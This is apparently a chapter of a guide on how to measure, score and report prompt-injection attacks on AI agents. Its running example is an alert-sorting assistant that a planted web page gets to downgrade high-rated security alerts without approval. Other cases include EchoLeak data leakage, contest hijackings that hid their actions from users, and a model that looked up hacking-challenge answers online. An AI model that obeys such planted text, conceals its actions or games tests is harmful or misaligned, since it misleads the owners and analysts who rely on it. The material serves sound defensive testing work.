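A model's explanation can leave out a cause of its answer even when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that showed systematic biases on ordinary questions and justified their answers without mentioning those biases.

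*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends stated reasoning against part of this criticism. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that keyword searches can mislead because a model may mention a hint that didn't influence it. The experiments used only models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results might not hold for larger ones. But the argument about keywords applies to models of any size, so even if the reasoning in run 17 quotes the planted page, that doesn't prove the page changed the outcome.

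Hint experiments show that a hint changed the model's answer by comparing its answers with and without the hint. Testers can use the same method for narrower questions. For example, the alert-sorter followed the page's instructions far more often when the domain was new to the company, and its reasoning might mention that it found no earlier records of the domain. To test whether the missing records made the difference, testers can add or remove the earlier records for a single alert and change nothing else. The stated reasoning helps here by suggesting what to change first.

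### What counted as proof at DEF CON

In August 2024, hackers and AI researchers at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, argued about how much evidence is enough. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes a contest there to find flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days, 495 participants filed 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The model is now old, but similar arguments are likely whenever somebody reports a failure that happens only some of the time.

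The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. A panel of judges asked whether each report was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. The contest software logged every prompt and output, so participants couldn't submit only the failures. Even so, spot checks found several reports whose claims didn't match their data.

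Most of the disputes were about single prompts. Many participants treated the model like ordinary software and submitted one prompt that produced a harmful answer. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they demonstrated a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic. This frustrated one security engineer, so the panel began to pay $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants then found they could mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, and at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks. This frustrated the engineer again, but he went on to build more systematic cases and earned $2,350, nearly a third of the total payout.

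McGregor and colleagues include members of the panel, so their account mainly gives the judges' side. The judges' position is reasonable for a claim about rates. If the documentation already states that a filter misses some harmful requests, one more miss proves nothing new. But the engineer's instinct is right for an absolute rule. If an assistant must never downgrade an alert without approval, one properly documented violation shows that it can. The wording of the objective therefore partly determines how much evidence a tester needs.

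The panel also learned that it had misunderstood the system under test. OLMo came with a separate filter, WildGuard, and the judges expected every request it flagged to be refused. Instead, the contest software sent the request to OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, and the model sometimes answered anyway. Participants couldn't see this arrangement, and many of their reports reflected it, directly or indirectly. A developer with a transcript of only the prompts and answers would have blamed the model or the filter for a fault in how the two were connected.

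In another case, a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The documentation used in the contest could be read as supporting this use, so the panel accepted this as a flaw and changed the documentation to exclude legal advice. The change warned users not to rely on the model for legal advice, but presumably did not stop the model from giving it.

OpenAI has since set a numerical standard of proof for one kind of flaw. Its Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports that an outsider's text can hijack a user's agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. The attack on the alert-sorter would fail that test at its overall success rate of 28%, but would narrowly pass at the 52% that the testers found for new domains. The threshold is an easy way to exclude freak results, but it is less suitable as a measure of danger, because a 28% success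 rate won't deter an intruder who can try again.

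## Measuring attacks that succeed only some of the time

Run 17 proves that an outsider's web page can get the alert-sorter to downgrade a high-rated alert. Its transcript would look the same whether the attack worked nine times in ten or once in ten thousand, so testers have to count failures as well as successes to learn how often it works.

The attack success rate is the share of trials that produce the failure defined beforehand. Two testers can get very different rates from the same records if they differ on what counts as a trial.

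### What counts as a trial

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models by planting text in emails, files and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Participants made 271,588 attempts, not counting duplicates, and submitted 67,634 attacks for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

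The researchers divide successes by attempts rather than by submissions. This better estimates an attacker's odds, because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit. But nobody judged the unsubmitted attempts, so any successes among them count as failures.

Developers also report rates per scenario. A scenario is one task with one place for the attacker's text, and testers count it as broken if any attempt on it succeeds. For its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. With the model's reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. The rate per scenario was therefore 1 in 14, or 7%. Within the broken scenario, about 7.5% of attempts succeeded, and an owner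 whose product resembles that scenario should plan for this rate.

A rate per adversary is the share of attackers who succeed at least once with the time and attempts they have. This is closest to what most owners want to know, but measuring it takes many attackers with realistic skill and patience. The contest had many participants, but a few skilled ones had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues report rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. They call these an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in one turn, because participants knew more about the target than real attackers usually would. That seems too reassuring, because an average over 464 people includes beginners, and a skilled attacker could do much better.

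### How precise 14 out of 50 is

For the alert-sorter, a trial is one high-rated alert that the assistant processes while the planted page is on the web. The invented result was 14 failures in 50 trials, or 28%. Another 50 trials might easily produce 10 failures or 18, so the report should give a range as well as the rate.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples and low rates, partly because it never goes below zero, as the simplest textbook interval can. Its two ends are:

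(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.28 and n = 50, the interval is (0.318 ± 0.130) ÷ 1.077, or about 17.5% to 41.7%.

The range narrows slowly as runs are added, and the testers would need roughly 310 runs to get within 5 percentage points either way. Whether the extra runs are worthwhile depends on what the owner will do with the result. If the owner would remove the assistant's permission at any rate above 5%, 4 failures in 10 runs would have been enough, because the interval for that result is about 17% to 69%.

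The testers can't calculate an interval from run 17 alone, because they picked it out of the 50 runs for having succeeded. An example chosen that way is compatible with any success rate above zero. If they had planned a single run and it had succeeded, the formula would give an interval of 21% to 100%.

### Ten attempts instead of one

An intruder who fails may try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For ten attempts at 28%, that is 1 − 0.72¹⁰, or about 96%. The ends of the Wilson interval give 85% and 99.5%, so at least one of ten attempts is likely to succeed at any rate in the interval.

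The 96% figure depends much more on the two assumptions. Independence means that one failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success, and a common rate means that every attempt has the same chance. The second assumption is already false for the alert-sorter, where the attack worked in 52% of runs with new domains and 4% of runs with familiar ones. Suppose an intruder had to use the same kind of domain for all ten attempts, with an even chance of getting either kind. The chance of at least one success would be 99.9% with a new domain and 34% with a familiar one, for an average of 67%, compared with 96% under the two assumptions.

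The same thing happens whenever susceptibility varies between targets but stays the same from one attempt to the next. The attack succeeds against easy targets on the first or second attempt, so further attempts on them add nothing, while attempts on the hard ones keep failing. The average rate hides this because it spreads the successes evenly across targets. The 96% would be correct if the kind of domain changed at random with every attempt. An intruder who knows to buy a new domain gets the 99.9%.

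The formula also assumes that nobody reacts. Each failed attack on the alert-sorter leaves a high-rated alert in front of an analyst, and the company would probably block the intruder after two or three, so the intruder may not get ten attempts. Someone who sends the same email to a thousand companies' assistants doesn't have this problem. At a success rate of only 0.1%, and with the same two assumptions, that person has a 63% chance of hijacking at least one assistant.

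### What repetition did in the 2025 hijacking evaluation

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published measurements of repeated attacks in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The evaluation used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, a messaging service and a bank. Each scenario gives an agent a legitimate task and hides instructions for a malicious one in the data it reads. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to such attacks.

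The staff chose five malicious tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the staff tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. But the average success rate after 25 attempts was 80%, so in about a fifth of the cases all 25 failed. The agent's susceptibility must therefore have varied widely between cases, and the usual formula would have greatly overestimated the risk in the resistant ones.

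The 57% average also combined very different harms, so an owner who saw only that figure would not know which attacks worked often or how much damage they could do. Persuading the agent to download and run a malicious script worked often and could have given an attacker control of the user's computer. Stealing files worked less often, but CAISI rightly warns against dismissing it for that reason.

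Better attacks raised the success rate more than repetition did. The staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. This rise of 70 percentage points isn't directly comparable with the rise from 57% to 80% from repetition, but it is good evidence for adapting an attack before measuring it.

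### System cards, one attempt and many

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, usually published at release. Several of Anthropic's cards give prompt-injection results by number of attempts. The table compares these results with the CAISI result and with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| System and test | One attempt | More attempts | Formula's prediction |
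|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed scenarios | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, mixed scenarios | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

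The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's account of that model's February 2026 card. The last two rows are from Anthropic's July card, which uses a benchmark run by Gray Swan, the security company that also hosted the contest. Every measured figure is below the prediction, as expected if some scenarios are much harder than others. Testers therefore have to measure the risk from a determined attacker rather than calculate it from a single-attempt rate.

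The number of attempts can change which system looks safe. Opus 4.5's 4.7% might be tolerable for an assistant that an attacker can reach only once, but hardly anyone would accept its 63% over repeated attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in one attempt than Opus 5 did in fifteen. That comparison needs some caution, because Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had additional safeguards.

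A large gap between two models in success rate per attempt can nearly disappear when testers count the scenarios in which an attacker succeeds at least once. In September 2026, Anthropic published results from a stronger version of Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With reasoning on, it succeeded in 19.5% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 5 and 56.9% on Claude Fable 5.1, nearly three times as often. But it broke 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once for Sonnet 5 and 38 for Fable 5.1, so somebody facing a patient attacker would have little reason to prefer either model. When Anthropic added software that inspects incoming text for planted instructions, Fable 5.1 had the lower success rate per attempt (12.8% against 15.8%) but one more broken scenario (36 against 35). One scenario is too small a difference to prove anything, and these results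 don't establish that either model is safer.

Changing the attacker had a bigger effect. On the same 40 scenarios, the previous version of the same tool succeeded in 2.7% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.3% against Fable 5.1. The stronger version succeeded in 90.9% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.9% against Fable 5.1. A company that had chosen Opus 5 because of the first pair of figures would have chosen the model more vulnerable to the stronger version.

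Some of these numbers combine results from two models. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, may answer instead. All the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The combined figure is the right one for a penetration test, because customers and attackers get whichever model answers, but it would be a poor guide for a company that used Fable 5.1 with a different fallback.

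Newer models have the same ambiguity. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 roughly matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers but did worse than two of them on the Gray Swan benchmark. Some developers publish too little to compare. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a single robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks, where higher is better. That score can't be compared with Anthropic's attack success rate of 31.5% per attempt, which was measured on a browser agent against an attacker that adapted as it went.

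### When fifty runs are worth fewer

Confidence intervals account only for random sampling variation. They assume that the runs are independent and resemble the attacks the owner is worried about, and both assumptions can easily be false.

Suppose the testers had used only 5 alerts and run each one 10 times. Runs that share an alert tend to turn out alike, so the tenth run adds less information than the first. To account for this, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per alert and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 50 runs give about as much information as 9 independent ones. The interval around 28% would then widen to roughly 9% to 60%. The testers avoided this problem by using 50 different alerts, but every run used the same planted page, so the 28% applies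 only to that page, and the intruder's next page may succeed more or less often.

The measured success rate also depends on which scenarios are tested. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. The rate was 4.1% when the model worked through a graphical screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use, so the overall figure depends on how many scenarios of each kind Gray Swan included. Opus 5's rate for 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in the July card to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark from 28 scenarios to 37 and Anthropic had included the effect of the fallback model. The two figures are not directly comparable, and the rise may not mean that the model became less safe.

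Benchmarks like this one also consist of attacks selected because they had worked. Such attacks are stronger than an average attempt, which is useful for a stress test. But they can overstate the vulnerability of the models that contestants originally attacked, because the wording was often tailored to them. Anthropic now leaves those models out of its comparison. These benchmarks may understate a new model's vulnerability, since nobody has yet tailored an attack to it.

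Testers can fool themselves in the same way. Suppose they write 20 versions of the planted page, try each 5 times and report the best. Even if every version has a true success rate of 28%, there is a 95% chance that at least one will succeed 3 or more times, for an apparent rate of 60% or higher. They can avoid this by choosing the page first and then measuring it on fresh runs, as the testers did with the alert-sorter and as CAISI did by holding back some of its tasks.

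### Graders that make mistakes

Testers usually use a program to decide which runs succeeded, because few want to read thousands of transcripts. In the contest, one program checked whether the agent had taken the target action, and another judge scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on points such as whether it concealed the attack. A reply had to score above 7 to pass. Dziemian and colleagues based that pass mark on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on their own data.

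Even an exact check can overstate a model's skill. CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved three tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, by looking up the solutions online. The answers were correct, so an automatic check would have counted them as successes even though the model hadn't used the skill being tested.

False positives do the most damage when the true rate is low. Imagine 1,000 runs of an attack that really succeeds 1% of the time, and a grader that detects 90% of the successes but also flags 2% of the failures by mistake:

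- Of the 10 real successes, the grader flags 9.
- Of the 990 failures, it flags about 20.

The grader reports 29 successes in 1,000 attempts, or 2.9%. This is nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the reported successes are false positives. If the true rate were 28%, the same grader would report 26.6%, an error few people would worry about.

Repeated attempts make this problem worse. If testers call a scenario broken after any success in 200 attempts, this grader would wrongly mark a perfectly secure system as broken in about 98% of scenarios. A count of broken scenarios is therefore unreliable until someone has checked the successes it is based on.

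When the rate is low, the simplest check is to have a person read every flagged run. Reading 29 transcripts might take an afternoon. The person should also read a random sample of the other 971, because the grader may have missed some successes. Testers can instead correct the reported rate by subtracting the false-positive rate, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. Here this gives the true 1%. But if the testers had estimated the false-positive rate at 2.5% instead of 2%, they would have got about 0.4%, so reading the transcripts is safer.

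### How much evidence is enough

There appears to be no agreed number of runs or minimum success rate for an attack to count. Allahbakhsh and colleagues base the number of trials on the system's impact, how much its behaviour varies and how severe the violation is. OpenAI's 50% rule applies only to its own bug bounty.

How many test runs are sensible depends on the decision they inform. If an agent can delete the only copy of a customer's records, one well-documented successful attack is enough to justify removing that permission, provided a control run makes ordinary error an unlikely explanation. Another 200 runs would give a better estimate of the success rate, but the owner would remove the permission whether the rate was 1% or 30%. An attack that gets the alert-sorter to write a limerick may need no action even if it works in 45 of 50 runs.

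The success rate matters most between these cases, where the harm is real but recoverable and the remedy has drawbacks. Suppose that requiring an analyst to approve every downgrade would take two hours a day. The owner might accept that to stop an attack that works 28% of the time, but not one that works once in a thousand attempts. In such cases, the testers need enough runs for the whole interval to fall on one side of the rate at which the owner would act.

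The tester and the system's owner should agree on that rate and on the number of runs before starting. The estimate will be biased if the tester keeps going until the result looks impressive, or if the owner stops the test early because no attack has succeeded yet. They should also agree on how many attempts a realistic adversary would get. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time is a minor risk if an outsider can reach the assistant only once, but a serious one if the outsider can try every night for a year. Even after 50 runs with no successes, the true rate may still be several per cent.

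## Rating and reporting findings

The testers know that the planted page works in about 28% of runs. A severity rating is supposed to help the owner decide whether to deal with this problem before or after the others in the report, such as an out-of-date web server.

A conventional report opens with a page or two for managers on what an attacker could do to the business. The scope, dates and methods follow, then the findings in order of severity, and finally the detailed evidence. According to Allahbakhsh and colleagues, a strong finding specifies the vulnerable condition, what the adversary needs, the steps, the resulting state of the system, and the conditions under which the attack works.

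Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track these findings and rank them by risk. They don't expect them to act on every finding, so an inaccurate rating can leave a serious weakness in place.

### Scoring the planted page with CVSS

Many reports rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each vulnerability a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns the system and released version 4.0 in November 2023.

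The score in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) starts from 11 base metrics, which describe the vulnerability itself. Five cover how an attacker exploits the flaw. The other six cover the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in any other affected system. The table applies these metrics to the imaginary alert-sorter.

| Base metric | What it covers | Value | Reason |
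|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must get | Network | A website is enough |
| Attack Complexity | Defences the attacker must get round | Low | Nothing filters the retrieved page |
| Attack Requirements | Conditions the attacker doesn't fully control | Present | The software may not retrieve the page, or the model may ignore it |
| Privileges Required | Access needed beforehand | None | The outsider has no login |
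| User Interaction | Help needed from another person | None | The assistant looks up the domain by itself |
| Confidentiality | Disclosure of information | None | The outsider learns nothing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised changes to information | High | One false rating can hide an intrusion |
| Availability | Loss of service | None | Everything keeps running |
| The same three losses in other systems | Harm beyond the vulnerable system | None | The assistant and its ticket software count as one system here |

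These values give a base score of 8.2, which is in the High band (7.0 to 8.9). Much of the scoring fits the finding well. An outsider with no login can attack from anywhere, and CVSS has always recorded that well. The Integrity metric also suits the harm, because FIRST defines integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information. Integrity can be rated High even when an attacker can alter only a small part of the data, as long as the change has a direct, serious consequence.

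Two careful testers could still disagree on the score. One who rated the loss of integrity as Low, because the outsider can change only a single field, would get 6.3, which is Medium. Another might count the ticket software as a separate system, because analysts use it without the assistant. That tester would record the harm under a different metric, which would probably change the score.

### What the score leaves out

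The 28% success rate hardly affects the score. FIRST tells assessors to ignore the number of attempts when they rate Attack Complexity. Attack Requirements covers attacks that an adversary may have to repeat, such as race conditions, but it has only two values, so an attack that works 28% of the time and one that works once in ten thousand attempts would both get "Present". If the page worked nearly every time, the tester could choose "None", and the score would rise by half a point to 8.7.

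Earlier versions of CVSS had a metric for confidence in the report, which might have been a natural place to record the strength of the evidence. Version 4.0 removed it, according to *CVSS V4.0* by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

The model's permissions affect the score only through the harm that results from them. FIRST limits impact to a final outcome that the assessor is confident an attacker can achieve. If the alert-sorter also had permission to delete tickets, but the testers hadn't got it to delete any, that permission would probably not affect the score. This rule is sensible for a flaw in a file server but works less well for an assistant that chooses its own actions, because the next version of the planted page might request a deletion.

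Reversibility has only a minor role in CVSS. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) lists Recovery among the supplemental metrics, which never change the score. Recovery is also mainly about restoring a service after an attack. An analyst can restore the alert's high rating with one click, but that doesn't undo the intruder's overnight access to the network.

The scoring is strangest in its treatment of human judgement. Suppose the planted page had distorted the assistant's summary, and an analyst had read the summary and approved the downgrade. The tester would have to record that the attack needed another person's participation, which lowers the score, even though the attack would have defeated the analyst's review, the safeguard the owner relied on most.

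Some of this criticism is unfair, because CVSS measures the severity of technical flaws and leaves users to assess the rest of the risk. FIRST lists monetary loss and the number of affected customers as factors outside the scope of CVSS. It also provides environmental metrics that let an organisation adjust the score for its own defences, and strongly recommends using them. An owner who trusted the later check on downgrades could use these metrics to lower the integrity rating.

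Sorting a report by base score alone is a mistake. Testers should label the base score "CVSS-B", FIRST's name for a score that uses only base metrics, and print the chosen metric values beside it. They can put the success rate and anything else the score omits on the next line.

### Two schemes made for AI

The OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to put some of the missing factors into the number itself. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

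Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1. The alert-sorter might get 1 for autonomy, because it edits live tickets without approval, and 1 each for taking direction from ordinary language, acting on broad context and behaving unpredictably. Its limited tools and partly opaque reasoning get 0.5 each. It gets 0 for the other four factors (memory, changes of identity, work with other agents and self-modification), for a total of 5.

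With the default threat multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is 1.8 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 0.9. This raises the score from 8.2 to 9.1, which is Critical.

Even the zero for memory is debatable. The alert-sorter keeps notes between sessions, which would score 1 under OWASP's rubric. But OWASP's worked examples score a feature 0 if the attack doesn't use it, and the planted-page attack doesn't use the notes.

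The ten factors make a useful checklist. CVSS has no metric for autonomy or for the range of an agent's tools, and an owner should know about both. The arithmetic is less convincing, because the formula adds and multiplies ratings similar to the AIVSS scores that OWASP warns users not to average. OWASP gives the warning because the distance between 5 and 6 may not mean the same as the distance between 9 and 10.

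AIVSS also pushes most scores towards the top. OWASP applies it to ten example attacks, which range from Low to Critical under CVSS. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three are High. One attack, which gradually shifts an assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate results, rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP intends such increases, and says that a large one means the agent's powers matter more than the underlying flaw. But when nearly every finding is rated as urgent, the ratings don't give an owner with a limited budget much help in deciding what to fix first.

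The formula also produces odd results at the bottom of the scale. If a tester gets the alert-sorter to write a limerick without causing any harm, the CVSS score is 0, but the uplift is still 10 × 0.5 × 0.97, so the AIVSS score is 4.9, which is Medium. An assessor would presumably not score a limerick, but the same uplift inflates every other trivial finding.

The mitigation factor strongly affects the result. It is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The later check on downgrades would probably count as partial, which gives the alert-sorter a score of 7.5. With strong defences it would score 6.1, well below the CVSS score that OWASP describes as a "baseline risk floor".

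None of the score's inputs is a measured success rate. Unpredictable behaviour raises the score, even though it may be why an attack usually fails.

Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* is a simpler scheme that sorts flaws into types, such as prompt injection and model poisoning, and gives each a severity in words. For prompt injection, the rating depends mainly on whether an attacker can take another user's data or perform privileged actions, and on whether the victim has to do anything. The planted page would probably rate near the top because it changes a ticket without anyone clicking.

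This is easier to apply than a ten-factor formula and harder to mistake for a measurement. But Microsoft designed it to sort reports about its own products. It leaves out how often an attack works and would need some adaptation for another company's ticket system.

Nobody appears to have shown, for either scheme, that different assessors reach the same rating or that higher-rated flaws cause more harm. OWASP calls the value of 0.67 in its formula provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work. Spektion, a security vendor, still described AIVSS as an early-stage project at version 0.8 in mid-2026. For now, testers should treat an AIVSS score as a structured opinion. If they report one, they should include the ratings of the ten factors so that the owner can see where it came from.

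### Classes, instances and EchoLeak

A report also has to identify the kind of weakness found. Conventional security keeps two catalogues. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of mistake, such as SQL injection, which is CWE-89. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual vulnerabilities, such as an SQL injection in one version of one product. A vendor can fix a CVE with an update, but nobody expects to eliminate CWE-89, because programmers will keep making that mistake.

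Sinha and colleagues propose the same division for AI weaknesses that have no known fix. They would treat the lasting weakness as a class and each specific implementation of the attack as a distinct vulnerability. Testers would then not have to report "language models obey planted text" as something a developer could fix. The owner can close the finding about the alert-sorter while the class stays open.

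Existing vulnerability catalogues can already accommodate findings like this. Chen and Babar (2023), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, date the first vulnerability note for a CVE in a commercial machine-learning product to 2020. MITRE has since added CWE-1427, which covers software that fails to neutralise untrusted input before it reaches a language model's prompt. The alert-sorter's finding could be classified under CWE-1427, but it wouldn't get a CVE because only one company runs the system.

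EchoLeak, an indirect prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, did receive a CVE identifier, CVE-2025-32711. Copilot answers questions using a worker's emails and files. An outsider could email a worker disguised instructions, and Copilot might later retrieve the email while answering an unrelated question and leak confidential data to the outsider. The worker didn't have to open the email or click on a link. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

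Microsoft described EchoLeak as "AI command injection" and scored it 9.3 out of 10 under CVSS 3.1, the previous version. The score fits the attack fairly well because EchoLeak ended in a familiar harm, the loss of confidential data to someone with no account. User interaction would be harder to rate under version 4.0, because the worker had to ask Copilot something and FIRST now has a "Passive" value for people who take part unknowingly, for instance by viewing a tampered web page. The score also doesn't measure how often Copilot followed the email's instructions.

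Customers normally use a CVE to find out what to update. In this case they had nothing to install, but the CVE still gave them a public record of the flaw. Aim Security named the broader weakness "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text causes a model to use data the text's author has no right to see. Microsoft fixed one instance, but other assistants that read both strangers' emails and private files may have the same weakness.

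Deciding what counts as one instance is harder when many products share a model. A flaw in a shared software library usually gets a single CVE, and each vendor checks whether its product is affected. But planted text may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another that uses the same model, so a single entry for the model could alarm some owners needlessly and give others too little information. A reasonable rule would be to give the model its own entry if changing the model would stop the attack everywhere, and otherwise to list each affected product.

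### A poor finding and a better one

The table shows two reports of the same invented attack.

| Part | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The model was fooled | An outsider's web page can lower the severity of a high-rated alert |
| Adversary | A hacker | Anyone with a website who can mount an intrusion from a domain they own; no login needed |
| Behaviour | The AI gave a wrong answer | The assistant retrieved the page, followed its instructions and set the ticket to low without an analyst's approval |
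| Evidence | A screenshot | 14 of 50 runs with the instructions in the page and 0 of 50 without them; 13 of the 14 involved domains new to the company; logs attached |
| Consequence | Could lead to a catastrophic breach | Analysts may respond late or not at all; a later check stops some downgrades, and these runs didn't include it |
| Severity | Critical | High (CVSS-B 8.2, values attached); an analyst can restore the rating but not the lost time |
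| Remedy | Make the model more robust | Remove the assistant's permission to lower high ratings, then retest with this page and new ones |

The poor title would fit the limerick just as well. Some managers read only the titles, so the better title names the outcome the owner wanted to prevent.

Describing the adversary precisely, rather than as "a hacker", lets the owner check whether the attack is still possible. For example, if a finding describes an outsider who reaches the assistant through the open web, and the company has recently stopped the assistant from reading the web, the owner would see at once that this outsider can no longer reach it.

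Whether anyone fixes the problem might depend on the detail about new domains. A developer trying to repeat the attack may pick a domain already in the company's records, because those are the easiest to find, and the attack would then probably fail. The 0 of 50 result is for readers who suspect ordinary error.

The better version should be more persuasive because it claims less about consequences. The owner knows about the later check and would have good reason to distrust a report that predicted a catastrophe without mentioning that check.

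Including the CVSS values behind a "critical" rating lets someone who disagrees with one of them, such as the integrity value, change it and see what difference it makes. If the report gives no reasons for the rating, the owner can only accept or reject it as a whole.

Finally, a named permission belongs to a particular team, which can remove it and prove that it is gone, whereas nobody can tell when they have finished making a model more robust. The better version still fits on one page, with the full nine-element record in an appendix.

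### Telling everyone who shares the model

The alert-sorter's owner can remove a permission without telling anyone. But other companies' assistants may use the same model and follow the instructions on the same page, and their owners would want to know.

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, and the two agree on a date for publishing it, usually after the vendor has released a fix. This works best when one vendor is responsible for the flaw. A flaw in a shared model may involve the model's developer, the cloud company that hosts the model, and hundreds of businesses that built products on it. Some of those businesses will have no address for receiving reports of flaws.

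Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose three changes for general-purpose AI:

- Researchers should use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow agreed rules of engagement.
- Providers should run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, with legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.
- New coordinating bodies should pass each report on to the other parties it may affect.

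They support the third proposal with evidence that jailbreaks and other flaws often transfer from one provider's system to another's. They also count as flaws some safety problems that a security team might turn away. This broad scope is probably right for a disclosure programme, but a coordinator would need a good way to sort reports if they included every complaint about a chatbot's opinions.

Sinha and colleagues likewise expect AI disclosures to involve more parties, and they suggest longer timelines. But each additional recipient and each additional month makes a leak more likely. A planted instruction is ordinary text, so anyone who receives the report can reuse it without technical skill, which is why OWASP considers the gap between a demonstration and a real attack negligible.

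A long delay before publication is also hard to justify when nobody expects a fix to the model, because it mainly gives product owners time to cut permissions, which may take only days. A sensible compromise would be to give the model's developer the working attack text, tell product owners only how the attack works and which permissions make it dangerous, and publish the finding without the text.

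Before reporting anything to the developer, the testers should try the page on the same model with different standing instructions, if the provider's terms allow it. If the attack stops working, the weakness is probably in how the owner set up the alert-sorter, and the developer could do little about it.

### What Article 15 requires

European law will give some of these findings more weight. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must also resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

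The article doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but "an input designed to cause a mistake" fairly describes the planted page. The article also doesn't require a penetration test or set a maximum attack success rate, so a provider has to argue that its protection is appropriate. A report with counts and a clear threat model would support that argument much better than a screenshot.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment to the Act that took effect in July postponed providers' high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. These duties would probably not apply to the alert-sorter, because the nearest high-risk category covers safety components of critical infrastructure, and the Act's recitals exclude components that serve only cybersecurity purposes.

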